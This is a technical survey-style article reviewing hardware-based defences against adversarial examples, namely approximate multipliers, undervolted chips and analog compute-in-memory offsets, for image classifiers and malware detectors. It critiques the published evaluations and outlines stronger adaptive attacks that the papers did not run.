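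New randomised and purification defences still report much higher accuracy under attack. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% for a purification method under a BPDA attack with the random seed fixed. Fixing the seed removes the noise from the attack, but BPDA failed badly against DiffPure. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised network under AutoAttack's mode for random defences, and 76.10% under 100-step PGD. The defence passes one of the usual checks, since an attack without gradients did worse than the gradient attacks. However, the PGD tests used only five draws per step, and Sitawarin and colleagues found AutoAttack's random mode even weaker than its standard mode against their own defence. An attack with many more draws, momentum and a loss on the averaged scores would be a stronger test of both defences.

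## Approximate multipliers shared by every device

Approximate computing uses simplified arithmetic circuits that save time and energy but sometimes give wrong results. The same two numbers always give the same wrong product on every chip of that design, so the errors are not random, even though they look like noise. *Defensive Approximation* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2020) proposed such circuits as a defence. It replaces the exact multipliers in a trained network's convolution layers with approximate ones and leaves the weights unchanged.

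### How the multiplier errs

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The defence approximates only the multiplication of the mantissas, because errors in the exponent could ruin the network's accuracy. An array multiplier works like long multiplication: it multiplies the first number by each bit of the second, shifts the resulting rows and adds them up. Small circuits called full adders do the adding. Each takes two bits, $A$ and $B$, plus a carry from the column to its right, and outputs a sum bit and a new carry. Guesmi and colleagues use a cheaper adder called AMA5, which ignores the incoming carry and copies its other two inputs:

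$$\mathrm{Sum} = B, \qquad C_{out} = A$$

A carry has twice the weight of a sum bit. The exact adder's outputs therefore total $A + B + C_{in}$ and AMA5's total $2A + B$, so the error is $A - C_{in}$. This is zero for half of the eight possible inputs and one unit in the adder's column, in either direction, for the rest.

A two-bit version of the array, where $A$ comes from the lower row, computes 3 × 3 by adding the binary rows 11 and 110. The rightmost column holds a single 1, which needs no adder. In the next column $A$ and $B$ are both 1, so an exact adder would output a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, but AMA5 outputs 1 for both. In the last column $A$ is 1, $B$ is 0 and the incoming carry is 1, and AMA5 correctly outputs a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. The result is 1011 in binary, which is 11 in decimal instead of 9. With the same wiring, 3 × 2 gives 8 and 2 × 3 gives 10.

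The actual circuit multiplies 24-bit mantissas. Guesmi and colleagues measured its errors on 100 million random products of numbers between −1 and 1. The circuit overestimated the magnitude 96% of the time, and larger operands generally gave larger errors. The average relative error was about 33%, and a tiny change in an operand could change the error abruptly. Networks using the multiplier still lost little accuracy on ordinary images. The accuracy of LeNet-5, a small network for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, fell from 97.93% to 97.67%, and that of AlexNet, a larger network, fell from 81% to 80% on CIFAR-10. The multiplier also uses about half the energy of an exact one.

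### Why the errors might stop an attack

Arithmetic errors can push an adversarial example back across a nearby class boundary, while most ordinary images lie further from the boundary. Guesmi and colleagues also argue that the approximate multiplier helps by making the network more confident. A convolution layer multiplies patches of the image by filters, and a patch that matches a filter gives large products, which the multiplier inflates most. On 1,000 images of digits, the correct class led the runner-up by more than 0.8 in probability for 74.5% of images with the approximate multiplier, and for fewer than 20% with the exact one.

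Higher confidence does not necessarily make a network harder to fool. If one class leads another by 1 in raw score, doubling every score raises the gap in probability from 0.46 to 0.76 but changes no labels and moves no boundaries. Guesmi and colleagues' comparison with another approximate multiplier, HEAP, also weakens the explanation. HEAP overestimates only 34% of products and tends to lower the feature scores, yet only 30% of PGD examples still worked against it, compared with 28% for the AMA5 design. The inflation may matter more for other attacks. With JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, 42% of examples still worked against HEAP and 9% against AMA5.

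### Attackers who do not know the circuit

Guesmi and colleagues first tested an attacker who has the network and its weights but does not know about the approximate hardware. This attacker builds examples on the exact network. In a second test, the attacker queries the approximate classifier, trains a substitute network on its answers and attacks the substitute. Every attack in the table succeeded 100% of the time against the exact classifier. Against the approximate one, the success rates were:

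| Attack | From exact network, MNIST | From exact network, CIFAR-10 | From substitute, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| HopSkipJump (uses only labels) | 2% | 12% | 0% |

The last three attacks look for the smallest change that works, and such examples often fail to transfer even without a defence, so their low figures are weak evidence. Still, not just any rounding would undo the Carlini-Wagner examples, since on CIFAR-10 they all survived ordinary BFloat16 arithmetic, a 16-bit format with much smaller errors than the approximate circuit. The PGD results are more interesting because they make it clear that the approximate circuit changes what the network computes, given that PGD examples usually transfer well and the two networks share the same weights.

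The substitute results are harder to interpret. It is surprising that Carlini-Wagner examples from a substitute trained from queries would fool the exact classifier every time. Guesmi and colleagues may have used a large margin, or counted only examples that had already fooled the exact classifier.

Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, tested what happens when the attacker raises the margin. They rebuilt the defence for two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, using 8-bit integer multipliers from a public library instead of the AMA5 design. As the adversarial examples became more confident, the share that the approximate network classified correctly fell below 20%. They also tried the multiplier as a detector, which flags an image if the exact and approximate networks disagree about it. The results for one multiplier against a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack were:

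| Network | Flagged, lower margin | Flagged, higher margin | Ordinary images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 68% (κ = 10) | 7% (κ = 70) | 29% |
| ResNet50 | 11% (κ = 30) | 0% (κ = 140) | 19% |

In three of the four cases the detector flagged adversarial images less often than ordinary ones. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the multiplier but did have to change the image more, with the mean $L_2$ change for VGG16 rising from 1.69 to 7.43. Samavatian and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, and their multipliers make different errors from AMA5, so the same margins might not defeat the original design.

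Other studies found that the effect depends heavily on the multiplier. Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, built ten kinds of attack on exact networks and tried them on networks with 8-bit approximate multipliers. Some approximate versions of LeNet-5 did much worse than the exact one. PGD with a budget of 0.05 lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point on the exact network and by 23 points on a version with one of the least accurate multipliers. An attack that reduces the image's contrast lowered accuracy by 0.06% on the exact network and by 53% on an approximate one. Versions with more accurate multipliers behaved much like the exact network. Under most attacks, approximate versions of AlexNet also behaved much like exact AlexNet.

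*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) also reported mixed results, with two other multiplier families. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose by up to 12 points in some settings, but one coarse multiplier lowered it by up to 30 points for ResNet-50. The samples appear to have been small, since the changes reported for LeNet-5 are all multiples of 1/64. This suggests a test on 64 images, in which a single image changes accuracy by about 1.6 points.

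In *Leveraging Quantization and Approximate Computing to Enhance Adversarial Defense*, Elias (2025) searched for the best approximation level for each layer of a ResNet-32 network. Reducing the network to 8-bit numbers greatly improved accuracy under PGD, and approximation added another 2 to 6 points. The approximation that added 6 points lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 points. Elias prepared the adversarial images in advance on networks with exact multipliers, so the attack never adapted to the approximation.

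### The white-box tests

Guesmi and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to the approximate classifier. Generating one adversarial example on their emulator took five to six days, so they ran only Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, on a few MNIST images. Fooling the approximate network took a larger change than fooling the exact one, with an average increase in $L_2$ distance of 1.23 for Carlini-Wagner and 5.12 for DeepFool. A minimum-distortion attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and the large difference between the two attacks suggests that DeepFool often missed closer adversarial examples.

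In *Defending with Errors* (2022), the same group used a faster BFloat16 version of the multiplier and ran FGSM and 40-step PGD on more data. They kept the first convolution layer exact for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because approximating every layer cost too much accuracy. They tested images that the exact network had classified correctly:

| Dataset | Budget ($L_\infty$, pixels from 0 to 1) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
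|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 80% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 80% | 90% |

On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD was also 90% at a budget of 0.06.

The MNIST result cannot reflect real robustness. A budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image a uniform mid-grey. All digits would then look identical, and no classifier could get more than about one in ten right. The 85% accuracy therefore means that PGD failed to find adversarial examples that must exist.

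The results also show several warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. One-step FGSM beat iterative PGD on both datasets. Some images stayed correctly classified no matter how large the budget was. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the approximate network 10% of the time with full access, but 31% of the time when the examples were generated on the exact network. This last comparison is rough because the two tests used different number formats and possibly different budgets.

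*Defending with Errors* reports that the gradient with respect to the input shrinks to almost zero as approximate layers accumulate, so PGD stops moving the pixels. Guesmi and colleagues count this as part of the protection, but it is an obfuscated gradient, which an attacker can replace.

Guesmi and colleagues write that the attacker had "full access to approximate gradients", but neither paper explains how they differentiated through a multiplier whose output jumps. They did not use BPDA or an equivalent method. *Defending with Errors* notes that the errors do not change over time for the same input, so an adaptive attack using a surrogate for the gradient should be possible, but they did not run one.

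### An attacker who has the design

The natural BPDA attack treats each multiplication as exact on the backward pass:

1. Run the current image through the approximate network, with all its errors.
2. Compute a loss from the raw scores, since probabilities close to 0 or 1 can make the gradient vanish.
3. Work backwards through the layers as if each product were exact, so that the slope of $a \times b$ with respect to $a$ is simply $b$.
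4. Take a PGD step and repeat.

In the two-bit example, the forward pass would use the wrong product, 11, and the backward pass would use the ordinary slope, 3. The attacker can get the backward pass from the exact network, which has the same weights and almost the same accuracy. This backward pass may be an imperfect guide, because with an average error of 33% per product, some slopes will be badly wrong, and the errors could compound over many layers. An attacker could improve it by fitting a smooth curve to the measured products. Running HopSkipJump directly against the approximate classifier would avoid gradients. Fixed errors help this attack too, because the same query always returns the same label.

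None of this requires access to the victim device. The circuit's errors don't vary randomly between runs or devices, so any chip of the same design running the same network computes exactly what the victim computes. An attacker can buy one, build the adversarial example on it, and expect the same result on every other unit running that network.

A simulator would work just as well, and it need not be slow. Each AMA5 adder only copies its inputs, so an array made entirely of them does no addition, and each output bit is the product of one bit of the first number and one bit of the second. In the two-bit example, the result is always $x_0y_0 + 2x_1y_0 + 8x_1y_1$, where $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the last bits of the two numbers and $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the first. The BFloat16 version multiplies 8-bit mantissas, so a table of 65,536 products describes its mantissa multiplier completely.

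The five to six days per example were therefore due to one emulator and would not stop an attacker. *Defending with Errors* reports that running the BFloat16 version of LeNet-5 once takes about 9 seconds on a laptop processor. At that speed, an attack with 10,000 queries would take 25 hours. Faster tools exist for 8-bit networks. *AdaPT* (Danopoulos, Zervakis and colleagues, 2022) sped up the emulation of approximate networks by up to 53.9 times, and Elias tested about 1,500 configurations of ResNet-32 in 14 hours on a laptop with a graphics processor.

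The design is also public. The code repository *Implementation of our proposed defense strategy against adversarial attacks* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2021) contains the multiplier and the layers that use it. A manufacturer could keep a different circuit private, but only until someone examined one of its chips.

Guesmi and colleagues criticise a rival defence, which reduces the precision of the network's numbers, as deterministic and therefore open to reverse engineering. They argue that their own defence is safer because its errors depend on the input. But a fixed circuit with input-dependent errors is also deterministic, and Samavatian and colleagues make this objection to approximate multipliers in general. None of the later studies ran BPDA or a direct query attack on the AMA5 design, so nobody has measured its robustness against an informed attacker. The evidence so far supports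 only the claim that the design stops many adversarial examples built on the exact network.

*Defending with Errors* suggests randomising the errors as a possible defence against adaptive attacks. An attacker could then respond by applying EOT to simulated runs of the circuit.

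## Attacks on undervolted chips with random noise or a second device

An undervolted chip also makes arithmetic errors, but unlike those of an approximate multiplier, they differ from chip to chip. An attacker who buys one unit of a product therefore cannot assume that every other unit will respond to an image in the same way. Majumdar and colleagues built a defence on this idea in 2021 and tested it against two adaptive attacks. The defence detected between 81% and 100% of the adversarial images, but the attacks were weaker than they could have been, and the attacked devices were only simulated.

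### How a low voltage causes errors

A digital chip works in time with a clock, and every signal must get through all the logic gates on its path before the next tick. The time a gate needs depends on the supply voltage $V$ and on the threshold voltage $V_{th}$ at which its transistors switch on:

$$t \propto \frac{V}{(V - V_{th})^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is typically between 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0.3 volts and $\alpha = 1.5$, for example, lowering the supply from 0.85 to 0.65 volts makes a gate about 50% slower. On the longest paths, the chip may then read a bit before it has settled, which is called a timing fault. Low voltage can also make memory cells flip the bits they store.

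Majumdar and colleagues divide the voltage range into three regions. A chip makes no errors in the safe region, makes occasional errors in the critical region, and stops working in the crash region. In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) measured these regions on three identical boards running neural networks. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. The boards normally ran at 850 millivolts. On average, the networks lost no accuracy down to 570 millivolts, their accuracy fell rapidly below that, and the boards stopped responding at 540 millivolts.

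The critical region was therefore only about 30 millivolts wide, and the lowest safe voltage differed by 31 millivolts between boards, so a setting that causes errors on one board can cause none on another. Between 34 and 52 °C, boards also made fewer errors at a given voltage as they got warmer, so a fixed-voltage defence probably gives less protection as the chip heats up.

### Fitting the network to one chip's errors

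The defence of Majumdar and colleagues starts in the factory, where the manufacturer lowers the chip's voltage step by step. At each step, the manufacturer runs a self-test and records how often the chip makes errors, to find which voltages cause a useful number of errors without a crash.

The device then fine-tunes the network to its own errors, using less than 0.6% of the original training images (for ImageNet, fewer than 8,000). It runs the network forward at low voltage, so that the errors affect the output, and computes the weight updates at normal voltage. The network learns to reproduce the probabilities that the original network gave to all the classes, rather than a single correct label for each image. Fine-tuning is essential at high error rates. With errors in 2% of the values, the ImageNet network was almost useless without it, but with it the system accepted about 80% of ordinary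 images.

The defence can work in two ways. In correction mode, the device runs the fine-tuned network at low voltage and uses its label. This saves about 30% of the energy and, on average, gave the right label for 50% to 55% of adversarial images. In detection mode, the device runs the original network at normal voltage, then the fine-tuned one at low voltage, and flags the image if the labels differ. This takes twice as long as a single run at normal voltage and uses about 70% more energy. Average detection rates were 90% for VGG16 on ImageNet and 77% for DenseNet, another network, on CIFAR-10.

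Detection is easier than correction because errors often change an adversarial image's label to a third class. For one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the system flagged 96% of the images, but the low-voltage run gave the correct label for only 66%, so correction mode would still have misclassified the remaining third.

The two runs in detection mode differ in their weights as well as their errors. Training on the original network's probabilities instead of ordinary labels raised the average detection rate on ImageNet from 76.2% to 90.1%. Part of the detection rate therefore comes from the retraining, which an attacker can imitate without access to the victim device. Testing the fine-tuned network at normal voltage would show how much the hardware errors add to detection.

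### The two defence-aware attacks

In the first attack, the attacker knows the design of the defence but has no device that uses it. The attacker adds random noise to the network while building the adversarial example, hoping that the example will still work despite the errors on the victim's device. In the second, the attacker controls a device with the same defence and a known error profile, builds the example on it, and then uses the example against a device with a different profile.

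Both attacks used the $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, and the finished examples had a baseline success rate of 100%. Majumdar and colleagues then tested them on a new simulated device in detection mode:

| Error rate | Detected, random-noise attack | Detected, second-device attack | Ordinary images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 81% | above 80% |
| 0.4% | 90% | 88% | above 80% |
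| 0.8% | 96% | 95% | above 80% |
| 1% | 99% | 98% | above 80% |
| 2% | 100% | 100% | about 80% |

When the system detects every adversarial image, it also flags about one ordinary image in five. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, that would mean about 200 false alarms for every real attack. At some lower error rates, the system accepted more than 90% of ordinary images and detected over 95% of adversarial ones. However, that detection figure comes from the standard attacks, which ignored the defence.

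At a 2% error rate, the system detected 97% of those standard attacks on average, compared with 100% for the two defence-aware attacks. An attacker who knows about a defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't. The comparison is not exact because the average covers several kinds of attack, but it suggests that knowing about the defence helped these attackers little.

The samples were also small. Majumdar and colleagues used 100 adversarial images per attack in their main tests. If they used the same number here, the 81% is compatible with a true detection rate from about 72% to 88%, and the apparent advantage of a second device over random noise could be due to chance.

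### Simulated devices and real errors

Majumdar and colleagues tried to undervolt a real FPGA board. In the board's critical region, from 0.660 down to about 0.648 volts, the program that schedules the network kept crashing, which they attributed to the board's processor sharing a supply line with the accelerator. They instead injected random bit flips into the accelerator's 256 arithmetic units. The accelerator could not fine-tune networks, so they did that in a software simulation. The second device and the victim were two different simulated error profiles.

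In a comparison meant to validate the simulation, its accuracy closely matched that of the FPGA. But the errors on the FPGA were also injected, so the match shows only that the two ways of injecting errors give similar accuracy. The experiments did not include a second physical chip.

Real chips may resemble each other more than simulated ones do. The simulation draws each device's errors at random, whereas chips of one design have much the same longest paths. In *SecureVolt* (2023), Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh undervolted an Intel processor and had it multiply the same pairs of numbers many times. The sign bit and the eight lowest bits of the product never failed, because their paths through the multiplier are short. Additions never failed either. Part of the error profile therefore comes from the shared design, so an attacker may learn more from a second real chip than from a simulated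 one.

The same experiment also casts doubt on Majumdar and colleagues' assumption that the errors repeat within one chip. At a single voltage, one pair of numbers gave three different wrong products, and some pairs that failed in one run gave the correct result in another. In an early version of *Stochastic-HMDs*, a paper on malware detection, Islam and colleagues (2021) explain that whether a slow signal causes an error depends on the numbers being multiplied, what the circuit computed just before, and the temperature.

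Faulty memory behaves more predictably. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) describes it with two probabilities, one that a memory cell is faulty and one that a faulty cell causes an error when the chip uses it. At a fixed voltage, each chip's faulty cells stay in the same places, but those places differ between chips. The first probability describes per-device randomness and the second per-run randomness, and an undervolted chip may well have both. An attacker can average out only the errors that change from run to run, and fine-tuning helps most with those that stay in place.

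Setting the error rate precisely would also be difficult. On the Intel processor, the first error appeared after about a billion multiplications at 107 millivolts below normal voltage. At 115 millivolts below normal, it appeared after about 100,000, so a difference of 8 millivolts made errors about 10,000 times more frequent. A small drift in voltage could easily move a device from one row of the detection table to another, or make it crash.

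### The small margins of the examples

Carlini-Wagner examples transfer poorly even between undefended networks unless the margin $\kappa$ is large enough. Majumdar and colleagues do not report its value, but it was probably small. In their standard tests on VGG16, the attack changed the images by an average $L_2$ distance of 0.66 or 1.03, depending on the target class. *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, used the same attack on the same network with a margin of 10, and the changes averaged 1.69 and 2.24.

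The results for FGSM support this concern. FGSM is usually one of the weakest attacks, but it uses its whole perturbation budget, and it did better against undervolting than any other attack tested. When set to accept about 90% of ordinary images, the system flagged 70% of FGSM examples, compared with 96% to 100% for the $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner. In correction mode, the system gave the right label for only 10% of FGSM examples. The tests did not include PGD, which is stronger than FGSM.

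Majumdar and colleagues attribute the robustness to each device's unique errors, although they also write that the defence "is not device specific" and can work, to varying degrees, with whatever errors a device makes. Both statements could be true if every device has its own errors and all of them are useful. But in their experiments, the average detection rate differed by at most 4 points between flipping one bit, a quarter of the bits and half of the bits in each affected value, as long as they adjusted the error rate to accept the same share of ordinary images. This suggests that adversarial images with small margins are sensitive to almost any kind of error. If so, an image with a large margin might survive the errors of most devices, and the attacker would not need to know which device the victim has.

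### Making both runs agree

In detection mode, a successful image has to get the same wrong label from both runs. Neither of the two attacks appears to have aimed for this directly. Let $Z^0(x)$ be the scores of the original network in the error-free run, and $Z^e(x)$ the scores of the fine-tuned network on a device with error profile $e$. A stronger attacker would choose a wrong class $t$ and minimise

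$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\left( g(Z^0(x+\delta)) + \mathbb{E}_e\left[ g(Z^e(x+\delta)) \right] \right)$$

Here $g$ is the function $f$ from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which stops improving once class $t$ leads by $\kappa$. Suppose that $\kappa$ is 10 and that class $t$ leads by 12 in the error-free run but by only 3 on one simulated device. A bigger lead in the error-free run would not improve $g$, so the search concentrates on raising the lead on the device from 3 to 10.

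The attack could proceed as follows:

1. Simulate several dozen error profiles, or measure one on a purchased device and simulate the rest.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network to each profile. This is cheap, because the defence is designed to do it on a phone or in a car.
3. Run the current image through the original network and through several of the copies, with their errors.
4. Compute the gradient as if the bit flips were not there, as in BPDA, and update the image.
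5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then test the image on simulated devices that the attack has not used.

The attacker could also drop the first term and run PGD within a fixed budget. Against correction mode, only the part with the errors matters, because there is no error-free run to match.

Nobody has reported how well this attack works against undervolting. It could fail if the changes needed for the two runs conflict, or if the image needs a visible change to get a large enough margin on most devices. Experiments on similar detectors suggest that success depends heavily on the margin and the size of the change. For example, the approximate-multiplier detector in *DNNShield* also compared two runs, and raising the margin was enough to defeat it.

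*HASI* held up better. It compares a normal run with one that randomly leaves out some of the network's weights, leaving out more when the network is more confident. With the margin raised to 70, it still detected 84% or 96% of Carlini-Wagner examples on VGG16, depending on the target class. Undervolting as Majumdar and colleagues describe it does not adjust the error rate to each image, so it lacks this protection.

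Samavatian and colleagues also tested *HASI* against a defence-aware attack. This attack tries to make the network's probabilities for the adversarial image match those for a genuine image of the target class. A weight $\beta$ sets how much the match matters compared with keeping the change small:

| $\beta$ | Detected, VGG16 | Mean $L_2$ change, VGG16 | Detected, ResNet50 | Mean $L_2$ change, ResNet50 |
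|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 3.91 | 100% | 2.71 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 2.48 | 100% | 1.42 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 10.14 | 84% | 8.45 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 41.58 | 39% | 46.99 |

On ResNet50, the strongest setting got past the detector most of the time, but the changes were easy to see. An $L_2$ change of 47, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel image, moves every colour value by about 31 steps out of 255. However, the attack's objective had no term for the noisy run. Adding one might allow smaller changes, so these results do not show how well the two-run attack would do.

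An attacker who can query the victim device can also use its answers, which reveal whether the two runs agreed and, if so, on which label. The attacker can start from a genuine image of the target class that the device accepts and gradually move it towards the image they want to disguise, keeping only those steps after which the device still accepts the target label. HopSkipJump works in much this way. The device accepts the target label from the start, so the open question is how close the attacker can get to the image being disguised. Errors that stay fixed, such as those of an approximate multiplier, make the attack easier. Majumdar and colleagues tested neither this attacker nor one with full access to the victim device.

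### Undervolting with fresh errors on each run

In *SecureVolt*, Islam and colleagues treat the errors as per-run randomness. They skip the fine-tuning and the second run, and simply classify each image at low voltage. They measured how the Intel processor's errors were distributed and injected similar errors into five image classifiers in software. With one error per 100,000 multiplications, the accuracy of AlexNet on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell only from 87.5% to 84.8%. Its accuracy under attack was:

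| Attack ($L_2$ version) | Exact network | Undervolted, attack built on it | Undervolted, attack built on exact network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 10.1% | 81.1% | 77.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 5.5% | 79.6% | 69.1% |

Examples built on the exact network fooled the undervolted one more often than examples built on the undervolted network itself. This is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Islam and colleagues also noticed that their defence did better against white-box attacks than black-box ones, and suggested that the errors disturb the gradient at every step of the attack. Their black-box attack had larger budgets, which may explain part of the difference.

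On MNIST, at a higher error rate, the accuracy of LeNet-5 stayed at about 78% under an $L_\infty$ Carlini-Wagner attack as the budget rose from 0.01 to 1. This looks like a failed attack, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image with a different digit. Islam and colleagues report no attack that uses EOT.

The final version of *Stochastic-HMDs* (2023), by the same three researchers, applies undervolting to hardware malware detectors, which classify a running program by low-level features such as how often it uses each type of instruction. To evade a detector, an attacker runs many programs, records how the detector labels them, and trains a surrogate model on those labels. The attacker then inserts harmless instructions, such as adding zero to a number, into the malware until the surrogate classifies it as an ordinary program.

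Undervolting disrupts both stages of the attack. At an error rate of 10%, again simulated, a surrogate of the same type as the detector agreed with it on 75.5% of programs, down from 99%. If the attacker also had the detector's training data, agreement was 86%, but only 5.85% of the disguised malware got past the detector, compared with 84% without undervolting. The detector lost less than 2% of its accuracy on unmodified programs.

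The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the noise. Running each program several times and training the surrogate on the most common label would remove much of the noise. The attacker could also keep adding instructions after fooling the surrogate, to gain a larger margin. However, retrying is less useful here than against image classifiers, because the detector keeps checking a program while it runs and malware has to avoid detection many times in a row.

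### Undervolting only during training

A more recent proposal, *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, August 2026), limits the errors to training. The researchers undervolted a real graphics processor, an Nvidia RTX 3090, while it trained the networks, then ran the networks at normal voltage, without errors. The errors act as noise during training, which might lead the network to settle on weights that are less sensitive to small changes.

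They trained LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinary and adversarial training. Each network had a version trained at normal voltage and one at low voltage, with the same starting weights and random seed. For each network, they chose the lowest voltage at which training reliably finished:

| Network | Normal voltage | Training voltage | Power saved |
|---|---|---|---|
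| LeNet | 1.031 V | 0.806 V | 38.8% |
| VGG-6 | 1.031 V | 0.837 V | 33.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 1.031 V | 0.806 V | 38.8% |

Omidi and colleagues attacked the finished network using 100-step PGD with full knowledge of it. This test is much cleaner than those of the other undervolting defences, because the network gives the same output every time, the attacker can compute exact gradients, and there is no error profile to keep secret. Accuracy approached zero as they increased the budget, a check that many attacks on randomised defences fail.

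The networks trained at low voltage were more robust at every budget where either version had any accuracy, with both kinds of training. The advantage was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three. Omidi and colleagues call the results preliminary. The researchers plot the gains as curves without stating their size, and do not describe repeating the training with several random seeds. Two training runs can differ in robustness by chance, so it is not yet clear how much of the gain comes from the voltage.

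Their measurements also matter for defences that undervolt a chip while it classifies images. At the lowest stable voltage, nearly all the bit flips they found were in the digits of a number rather than its exponent, and a trained network was about as accurate as at normal voltage. Errors that small would probably not disturb many adversarial images either. Majumdar and colleagues, by contrast, flipped half of the bits in each affected value in their main experiments. Salami and colleagues found that a network on an FPGA can lose much more accuracy before the chip crashes, so the type of chip seems to determine whether it can make enough errors to protect a network and still keep running.

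## Analog memory chips fine-tuned one by one

Digital chips of the same design make distinguishable errors only when run close to a crash, but analog chips differ from one another even at normal voltage. Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, proposed using these differences as a defence. They simulated chips that each run a slightly different version of the same network, and tested whether adversarial examples built on one chip also fool another.

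### Where the differences come from

A compute-in-memory chip stores a network's weights in a grid of memory cells and multiplies inputs by them there, which saves the energy of moving the weights to a processor. Inputs enter as voltages, and the currents through the cells add up along each column to give a weighted sum. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column turns the current into a whole number because the later steps are digital.

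The ADC does this by comparing the current with a series of reference levels. Its transistors never match the design exactly, so these levels are slightly off. For example, an ADC whose levels are all two units too high reads a sum of 17 as 15, while the same ADC on another chip might read it as 18. Huang and colleagues treat this error, called the offset, as static, meaning that it doesn't change after manufacture. A large layer needs several grids, and the chip adds up their digitised sums, so the errors add up too.

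They simulated two types of 5-bit ADC. A flash ADC has 31 comparators, one for each level, whose independent offsets partly cancel out. A successive-approximation (SAR) ADC reuses one comparator, so all its levels shift in the same direction and the total error is larger. In both types, larger transistors reduce the offset. Designers can also add circuits that cancel it, but space next to the memory columns is limited.

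### Fitting the weights to the chip

The manufacturer loads the same trained network onto every chip, then fine-tunes it on each one separately. As with undervolted chips, only the forward runs include the chip's own errors. A computer calculates the weight updates, and the manufacturer then reprograms the memory cells. In the simulations, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images restored accuracy to 89–92%, compared with about 92% for the original software model.

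The new weights compensate for the offsets. If an ADC reads two units too low, for instance, fine-tuning tends to raise the sums that reach it. Each chip ends up with slightly different weights suited to its own ADCs. The idea began as a protection against copying. In *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020) found that weights fine-tuned for one simulated chip were only 40% to 70% accurate on others.

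### Three attacks on the same victim

The 2021 experiments used the $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack in three situations:

1. **Original model.** The attacker has the network as it was before fine-tuning and builds the adversarial examples on an ordinary computer.
2. **Read-out weights.** The attacker copies the fine-tuned weights from the victim chip and runs them on an ordinary computer, without the victim's offsets.
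3. **Second chip.** The attacker has another chip, fine-tuned to its own offsets. That chip runs each image forward, and a computer calculates the gradient in ordinary arithmetic, much as in BPDA.

Huang and colleagues ran these attacks on VGG-8 with 2-bit weights and on DenseNet-40, a much deeper network, with 8-bit weights. Each attack reduced the accuracy of the attacker's own model or chip to below 1%, and the second chip misclassified every image. The table gives the victim chip's accuracy on the same images. For each network, the offsets shrink from the top row to the bottom. The number after the ADC type is the width-to-length ratio of the ADC's transistors.

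| Network and ADC | Victim, no attack | Read-out weights on a computer, no attack | Victim, attack on original model | Victim, attack on read-out weights | Victim, attack on second chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, SAR 9 | 89.4% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 83.4% | 62.1% |
| VGG-8, SAR 10 | 90.9% | 83.9% | 75.1% | 78.8% | 64.8% |
| VGG-8, flash 9 | 91.4% | 89.3% | 74.1% | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| VGG-8, flash 10 | 91.5% | 90.5% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.3% |
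| DenseNet-40, SAR 9 | 91.0% | 20.0% | 84.6% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| DenseNet-40, SAR 10 | 91.5% | 35.3% | 83.1% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| DenseNet-40, flash 9 | 91.5% | 62.7% | 85.6% | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| DenseNet-40, flash 10 | 91.8% | 85.1% | 84.2% | 84.7% | 86.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, other chips keep more than 62% accuracy with VGG-8 and 85% with DenseNet-40. Those figures cover only the second-chip attack, and the attack using the read-out weights lowered VGG-8's accuracy to 51%. Even at 62% to 65% accuracy, the chip mislabels more than a third of the images. It would mislabel about 9% to 11% of the images without an attack, so the attack lowers accuracy by about 26 or 27 percentage points.

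### Stolen weights without the offsets

With the largest offsets, an attack using the victim's stolen weights was less effective than one using the original model. VGG-8 kept 83% accuracy under the attack on its read-out weights, compared with 74% under the attack on the original model. The stolen weights contain corrections for errors that the attacker's computer does not make. On that computer the corrections introduce errors, so the copy behaves differently from the victim and its gradients can point the wrong way.

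The corrections get smaller as the offsets shrink. In the last VGG-8 row, the read-out weights are almost as accurate on a computer as on the chip, and the attack that uses them is the most effective of the three. Improving the ADCs therefore makes leaked weights more useful to an attacker.

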